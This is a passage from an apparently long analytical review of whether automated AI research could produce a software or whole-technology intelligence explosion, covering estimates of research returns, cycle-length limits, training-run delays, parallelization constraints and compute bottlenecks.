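| 1.9 | 1.44 times as much | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

At an *r* of 1.2, labour needs to grow only 1.78-fold to keep the doubling time constant. It doubles instead, so the next doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. At an *r* of 0.8, doubling the labour is not enough to keep the doubling time constant, and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long.

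When *r* is slightly above 1, progress accelerates gently. At 1.2, progress becomes ten times faster only after efficiency has doubled about 20 times, a millionfold gain. Software might reach its limits before then, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1. The pace also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last. Ord uses *r* for an exponent, so his values are not comparable with these.

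It is safest to assume that efficiency gains add research labour when they reduce the compute needed to run AI. Other gains make training more efficient, letting a developer train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains also raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

### Estimates from past progress

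Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate *r* from periods when people did the work. If software efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the workforce doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

Chess programs offer unusually detailed data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish. They converted its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, into an equivalent gain in software efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing Stockfish. Their estimate of *r* is 0.83, which would mean that progress slows down.

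These data have two weaknesses. Each test is a computer run, so the input series may track computing power more closely than human effort. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, and a smooth equation fits such jumps poorly. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites the same paper for a more favourable figure, with returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software.

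Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI research, measuring labour by the number of different people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several published estimates, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The table combines his figures with the interval for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error.

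| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1. Its lower end is so close to 1 that, if the data had a modest upward bias, correcting it would mean the range no longer lies entirely above 1.

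Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half. This assumes a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, a constant *r*, and nothing else slowing progress. They use an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe when people work in parallel. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the difference shows that even a correct estimate of *r* is not enough to determine the speed of a takeoff.

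### What past data cannot show about full automation

The biggest problem with the historical estimates is that computing power grew rapidly during the same years. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because developers had more compute. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but only modest gains in small ones, so it would have been less useful to researchers if compute had stayed fixed. The measured *r* is therefore probably higher than it would be for a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips. How much higher depends on whether software progress stalls without more compute.

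Other errors could push the estimate up or down. Counting authors in one field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrows, which biases *r* if their numbers grow at a different rate. Most estimates also measure progress only in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They omit gains from later training and better tools for using the model, so they may miss a good deal of progress.

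Even perfect historical data would describe human researchers, and an AI workforce could be worth more or less than its numbers suggest. It could be worth more because a small gain in ability might produce ideas that no number of mediocre researchers would have found. For the opposite case, Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. If this pattern is common, doubling the number of AI researchers adds much less than the equation assumes. However, the agents' results came from a single run on one task, and better models may not run out of ideas so soon.

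Another difficulty is that economists have tested equations of this kind mostly on growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth. The equation must fail at some point, because some research steps must be done in sequence and computers can run only so fast, but we cannot tell where from historical data.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration without assuming full automation. They ask how much more productive research must become each time AI improves, and compare the answer with what has happened so far. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests.

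The condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times p \times q > 1$$

The first is the returns to research, as before. The second, *p*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. The third, *q*, is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.72).

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. They take *q* to be 6.5, based on comparing models' scores with their training compute. This assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise the score in the same way. The condition then requires *p* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

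A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 4.5 points roughly double it. With *r* at 1, that is just enough to reach the threshold, where the next doubling of efficiency takes no longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the observed figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, and it would need a strength of 1 to accelerate by itself.

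The result depends on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from research on pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Using 3.5-fold would lower the threshold to about 13%, while using tenfold would lower it to about 7%, which is below the observed 9% and would reverse the conclusion.

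Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are growing faster, *r* is lower for any given rate of algorithmic progress, and the threshold is higher.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It relies on a fourfold gain that staff estimated for their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Speeding up engineers also raises research output by a smaller factor, because research needs compute as well as labour.

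But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the value of each point. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is increasing, and Chan and colleagues take the calibration to mean that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The evidence that the loop is still too weak is reasonable for the period as a whole, but much poorer for the latest models.

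Laboratories could improve on these guesses by publishing how they divide their research budgets. If a laboratory spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory gets 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to calculate *p* as the share spent on running AI researchers multiplied by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. For *p* to reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, or all of it if the factor is 0.15. The factor's range comes from data published in 2023, and they found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

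### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Most versions of the equation treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency, even if most people would call it a gain in capability.

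Tadepalli shows that software progress can sustain its own acceleration only if AI both gets cheaper to run and learns new tasks fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks, the work that only people can do soon limits the pace of everything else. If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, a fixed number of chips has to cover more kinds of work, and the AI workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

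Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R} \qquad r_C = \frac{g_C}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here *g<sub>E</sub>* is the growth rate of efficiency, *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research labour, and *g<sub>C</sub>* is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. The harder it is to substitute between tasks, the faster AI has to take over the remaining ones.

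Tadepalli puts *r<sub>E</sub>* at 1.07. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models. This gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.4-fold growth in staff at leading laboratories. *r<sub>E</sub>* would be 1.36 with the price-based estimate alone, and 0.80 if research inputs also included compute for experiments, as in his highest figure for input growth. The central estimate is therefore too close to 1 to show which side of the threshold AI is on.

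Tadepalli's estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, but deriving it takes more steps. He starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how much research work consists of tasks of each length, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He uses the value of σ in *GATE*, 0.61.

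The weakest step in the calculation is inferring research ability from task length. Tadepalli fits his distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike a research project that lasts for months. An AI might handle long tasks of this type and still be poor at deciding what to investigate, so capability could limit progress more than the calculation suggests.

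To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs. Efficiency was sufficient in 56% of the draws, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the tighter limit, as it was in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency progress would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than measuring any other input.

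These results are consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has recently added to research, while Tadepalli's conditions concern what eventually happens if AI keeps improving. A loop can be below the threshold while people still do much of the work, then pass it once AI has taken over more of that work.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute and assumes that people always do some of the tasks. If AI did every task, his capability condition would no longer matter. The efficiency condition would remain, which is the original requirement that *r* exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli calculates that his central estimate would fall to the threshold if efficiency returns were about 6% lower.

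## How the length of each cycle limits acceleration

The returns to research, *r*, describe the strength of the software loop. They leave out the months that a training run takes and the years that a factory takes. Those delays are the basis of the main argument for expecting the whole-technology loop to be slow:

1. A whole-technology loop includes physical production.
2. Physical production takes years per cycle.
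3. A process moves at the pace of its slowest part.
4. Therefore, a whole-technology loop is slow.

A whole-technology loop includes physical production by definition, and that production currently takes years. The weak point is the claim that the slowest part limits the speed of the whole loop, which is true of only some processes.

### When the slowest part sets the pace

The claim holds when each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose every cycle of improvement took three months of software work followed by three years of factory building, and the next cycle couldn't begin until the factory was running. Each cycle would last 39 months. If AI did the software work instantly, a cycle would still last 36 months, and progress would be only 8% faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the time cannot be shortened, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most 1/*s*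 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, builds on this law.

But software can keep improving while a factory goes up, as it does in Drexler's account, and the new chips later multiply whatever it has gained. Because effective compute is compute times software efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up:

$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{software}} + g_{\text{hardware}}$$

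If software efficiency doubles four times a year and the stock of chips doubles once every three years, effective compute doubles four and a third times a year, compared with four times if the stock of chips did not grow. The slower hardware loop adds a little to growth without holding back the software loop.

The exception is a fast part that depends on the slow part's output. Software research, for example, may need more and more chips for its experiments, and economists often include this kind of dependence in their models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which AI automates research but growth stays bounded because some sectors or research steps are hard to improve. These "weak links" matter when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, which means that an abundance of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another.

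Even if software progress strictly depends on new chips, that dependence may take a long time to have any effect. Suppose a laboratory's existing chips could support a thousandfold gain in software efficiency before research stalled. Software efficiency that doubled every three months would reach that point in two and a half years, before a three-year factory project had delivered any chips. The shortage of chips would then stop the software loop, but a very fast takeoff could already have happened.

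Forethought answers the slowest-part argument in two ways. First, it argues that the slowest parts often contribute little. Basic materials science eventually improves chips, sometimes after a very long delay, but Forethought thinks that chip design and ASML's research matter more. This is a judgement, though the history of the industry supports it. Ord says it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique ASML's newest machines use to print circuits. Chips have improved far more often than once every few decades, which would have been impossible if the slowest contributor always set the pace.

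Forethought also argues that AI will automate the parts with the shortest delays first, and that the resulting innovations will shorten the longer delays. This is less certain, because physical delays can also grow. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to bring that compute into use. On current trends, a developer would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The estimate is extrapolated from projects that people plan and build, so it does not show how long robots would take to do the same work.

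### How short the cycles have to become

The standard equation for research also leaves out these delays. It treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain in software immediately helps to produce the next, whereas real feedback comes in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in jumps. A continuous equation is a good approximation when the steps are that short, but it may not be in AI development, where a single step can last months or years.

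The approximation affects the most dramatic prediction in the field. In the standard equation, any progress that keeps accelerating through its own feedback reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord wanted to know whether this would still happen if each cycle took time. He uses what he calls time-embedded difference equations, which track both the gain from each cycle and its length:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n) \qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

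*A<sub>n</sub>* is the AI's capability after *n* cycles. The gain from the next cycle, *f*(*A<sub>n</sub>*), depends on the capability at the start of that cycle. *T<sub>n</sub>* is the length of the *n*th cycle, and *t<sub>n</sub>* is the date it ends. Capability stays level during a cycle and jumps when the cycle finishes, so its graph looks like a staircase.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the lengths have no finite total, only a finite number of cycles can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the total is finite, infinitely many cycles fit into it, and capability passes every level unless the gains shrink so quickly that their sum stays below some limit.

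Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. In Chalmers's speed explosion, each cycle takes half as long as the last, so the infinite series ends within four years. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. The first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4.

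The speed explosion satisfies both conditions in theory, but it fails if making a new processor always takes some minimum amount of time. For example, if every cycle takes at least an hour, at most 8,760 cycles fit into a year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero, and this applies to software as well as factories. The theorem therefore gives no particular reason to think that the whole-technology loop is the slower one.

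A loop can improve very quickly without ever reaching infinite capability, as two of Ord's examples show. The first loop's cycle times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It never reaches infinity, even if each cycle multiplies capability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, where *A* is the current capability. The second loop's cycle times fall as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, and it does reach infinity, even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n*. If both start with a capability of 1 and a cycle of one year, the first loop's capability is 620 digits long after just over two years, while the second loop takes about a century to reach infinity.

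Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed cycle time, as long as each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last. If every three-month cycle doubles capability, growth is exponential, and capability rises 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two. If successive cycles instead multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it rises 1,024-fold in one year and about 69-billion-fold in two. An *r* above 1 could produce growing gains like these.

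Ord considers a milder course quite plausible, in which each cycle brings the same proportional gain and only the cycle time changes. While people do the research, growth is exponential. As AI takes over, the cycle time falls from human to machine timescales and growth accelerates. When the cycle time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until the AI approaches some limit and levels off. The acceleration in this scenario is temporary, but it could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a tenfold speedup of today's progress would fit a decade of it into each year.

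Ord's result also makes measurements of *r* a weaker basis for forecasting an explosion. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. Ord treats high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, but would also consider how those returns are changing and how quickly and how far the cycle time can fall.

### A fast loop against a strong one

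To see how cycle time and strength combine, suppose a software cycle takes three months, while a factory cycle takes three years and multiplies computing power by ten. In one version, software efficiency doubles every cycle. In the other, the gains fade, with the first cycle multiplying efficiency by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on.

| Time elapsed | Steady software gains | Fading software gains | Hardware gains |
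|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 year | 16 | 3.67 | 1 |
| 2 years | 256 | 3.98 | 1 |
| 3 years | 4,096 | 4.00 | 10 |

With steady gains, software has improved 4,096-fold by the time the factory finishes its first cycle, and the new chips add comparatively little. Software never improves more than 4-fold if its gains fade, because the exponents of 2 for successive cycles (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) add up to only 2. Nearly all of that improvement comes in the first year. The tenfold hardware gain from the first factory cycle then exceeds it, and a second cycle would bring the hardware gain to 100-fold.

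Software's short cycle guarantees it an early lead, but that lead may not last. To match the factory's gain over three years, software would have to improve by an average of about 21% per cycle, much less than a doubling. A software loop could therefore weaken considerably and still contribute more than hardware during the first factory cycle.

Forethought describes plausible scenarios that resemble both versions. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly but slows down after about three orders of magnitude. Progress then depends on hardware loops, which start somewhat slowly and eventually become extremely fast. In the "rapid" scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more and produces technology good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, so the hardware loops are already fast when software begins to level off. The worked example excludes this possibility because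 it fixes the factory cycle at three years.

### Training runs

The three-month software cycle in the example is about the length of a leading training run, and runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. Epoch expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs do not make economic sense.

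About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Their length is partly a choice, because developers have preferred larger runs to shorter ones. A developer whose AI could do research would have a stronger reason to finish each run sooner, because every new model would speed up work on the next.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, estimates how much this choice would slow acceleration. It assumes that, with AI research fully automated, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the figure could be as low as two or higher than ten. If developers also have to retrain the AI, they need to halve the training time, or training will take up a growing share of each cycle. They can do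 this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining slows acceleration more if acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two. The estimate also assumes that halving the computation halves the time, which requires developers to spread the work over enough chips. If they could not, the delay would be much longer. On the other hand, the estimate overstates the delay by treating research and training as separate steps, since researchers can keep looking for better algorithms while a model trains.

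Forethought also built a simple simulation, and its results support a fast takeoff much less. It begins when AI research has just become fully automated and software progress is already about ten times faster than today. The table gives the number of simulated months until capability becomes infinite.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
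|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining roughly doubles or triples the length of the explosion, rather than adding 20% as in the simpler calculation. The main reason is that the simulation starts with long training runs when software progress is already very fast. The simpler calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along, which they will have time to do if automation arrives gradually. The simulation is the better guide if automation arrives suddenly. Training runs are currently getting longer, which makes the 20% figure look optimistic, at least for an explosion that begins in the next year or two.

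A weakness of the simulation is that it lets the AI improve continuously as training proceeds, so no run has a minimum length. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum would prevent capability from ever reaching infinity, so the simulation's figures are more useful as rough estimates of the time until progress becomes extremely fast. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs first shrink to a month or less, or developers find large improvements that do not require retraining.

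### Improvements without retraining

Developers can make some improvements without waiting for a new model, by fine-tuning an existing one, giving it better tools or instructions, or making it cheaper to run. Forethought thinks developers could make and test some of these changes within a day. It cites an estimate that selected improvements of this kind were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

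A 30-fold increase is a little under five doublings, so by Forethought's central estimate it would be about enough to double the pace of progress once. Developers might combine several such improvements, and AI might discover better ones. But Forethought expects diminishing returns eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would again limit the pace. Ord has a similar doubt about the fastest loops, in which an AI system redesigns its scaffold (the surrounding program that gives it tools and manages its work) in seconds. He thinks the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

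No direct evidence shows how tightly training time would limit an automated laboratory. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training and more efficient training as ways around the problem, but say it is unclear how much either could help.

### Limits on parallel research

A larger workforce can shorten a research project only if its members can work on different parts at the same time. The standard research equation leaves out this limit. In it, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster.

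Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, asks how soon a robot factory could double its productivity. Someone has to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Today's engineers could not finish this within ten minutes using today's tools, no matter how many of them worked on it.

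He therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as a simulator that can test many factory designs at once. Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is another example. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together, limits the research. In its simplest form,

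$$L_{\text{effective}} = \min(L, P)$$

where *L* is the supply of research labour and *P* is the amount that existing methods can use at one time.

The outcome after full automation depends on how fast *P* grows. If *P* keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If *P* grows more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If *P* grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

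Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them, so little can be learned about *P* from past data. Automation could end the shortage of researchers abruptly. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. To apply after automation, an estimate of λ from human laboratories would have to hold for a workforce a thousand times larger.

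Coordinating people quickly gets harder as teams grow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law that the communication burden rises with the square of a team's size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in *P*. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to train more varied AI researchers, which would make a large workforce more useful.

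The argument shows that a limit exists at any given time, but not that AI laboratories are near it. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and the same amount of time. Fixing the time would help separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which progress levelled off as spending rose, was not designed to separate the two difficulties.

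Better coordination cannot remove every delay, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, and each takes 30 days of calculations that also have to run in order. The project will take 300 days whether the laboratory has a thousand chips or a million, though more chips would let it run other projects at the same time. AI with better judgement might skip some of the experiments, and better algorithms might reduce the calculation in each. After those savings, shortening the project further would require faster chips, so this part of the software loop would have to wait for hardware.

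## Whether software progress stalls without more computing hardware

Automated software research needs chips to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments that test their ideas. More efficient software lets the same number of chips run more AI researchers, but the chips available for experiments may not be able to run enough of them to make use of the additional researchers.

If each advance takes more experiments than existing chips can run, the software loop has to wait for new chips, so chip production limits its pace even though factories are not part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is fast for an industry, but full automation could enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold almost at once.

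### Many researchers and few chips

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 automated researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, or ten chips per researcher. If it adds 9,000 researchers but no chips, that falls to one chip per researcher. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and think for longer before testing anything. If that works well, research might go several times faster. If it works badly, most of the added researchers will be waiting for chips.

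The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. The table shows how many times faster research goes when the workforce grows but the number of chips stays fixed. It uses economists' standard formula and gives labour and compute equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | None |
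| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, research has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. That maximum is very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.5, research can at most double its pace, while at 0.91 it could go about a thousand times faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this formula to the standard research equation. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out a constant,

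$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda} \qquad F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is the compute available for experiments and γ is its weight in research. Labour *L* consists of the human staff and as many AI researchers as the remaining chips can run, so it grows with software efficiency *A*. All compute stays fixed. Whether progress accelerates then depends on σ:

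| σ | Condition for acceleration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | *r* must exceed 1, as before |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | *r* must exceed 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

If σ is below 1, research effort levels off as it approaches its ceiling. Progress then slows as problems get harder. The exception would be if problems got easier as software improved, but Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

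In the middle case, the returns to research, *r*, would have to exceed 3 if compute has a weight of about two-thirds in AI research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from its share of laboratories' research spending. Their central estimates of *r* are all well below that.

### What laboratories' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between compute and staff. In their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024, so a company that could easily substitute compute for staff should have bought far more compute per employee.

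The researchers had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year.

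The first version of the model counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can substitute for chips quite easily. The second counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If a laboratory's research compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

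Neither number deserves much confidence. The first falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, 0.89 would still allow research to go over 300 times faster, so the ceiling might not matter for a long time. The second number has a more serious problem, which they acknowledge. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the model's key input.

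The fixed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Experiments therefore used nine times as much compute as training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The two sources may define research differently, and an error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant over time. But nobody outside the companies knows whether it stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

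The comparison is still useful because it isolates the disagreement. Suppose doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ, because both inputs double together and it no longer matters whether one can replace the other.

If instead only experiments near the size of the largest training run are informative, the number of useful experiments stays fixed while the workforce grows. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed to train a given model, but the laboratory uses the saving to train a better model on the same chips, and a full-size test of that model takes as much compute as before. Chan and colleagues consider a software-driven explosion impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of training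 runs, and they find mixed evidence on whether it does.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The best evidence for a bottleneck comes from studies of which algorithms have mattered in the past. Hans Gundlach and colleagues directly measured the effects of algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023, whereas most earlier work had relied on figures in published papers. According to a summary in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the efficiency gains from new algorithms grew as models used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that pre-training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, or about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years.

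They illustrate the consequences with two simple models, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

$$\text{capability} = A \times T \qquad \text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If *T* stays at 100 while *A* rises from 10 to 1,000, capability in the first model rises 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000. In the second model it stops at 10,000, because algorithmic improvements beyond *A* = 100 have no effect until the developer gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer the second model as an extreme case, but they are firm that the first misdescribes AI progress so far. The first model is the conventional way to calculate software gains.

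If some software gains depend on larger training runs, slower growth in computing would slow software progress too. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In work for METR, Whitfill and two colleagues discuss how the size of the economy could limit further growth. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose the direct benefit of larger runs and some of the software gains they make possible.

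Still, laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. A developer expecting ten times more chips next year has little reason to study what works best with this year's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. Gundlach's result therefore does not show how much slower software progress would be with a fixed stock of chips.

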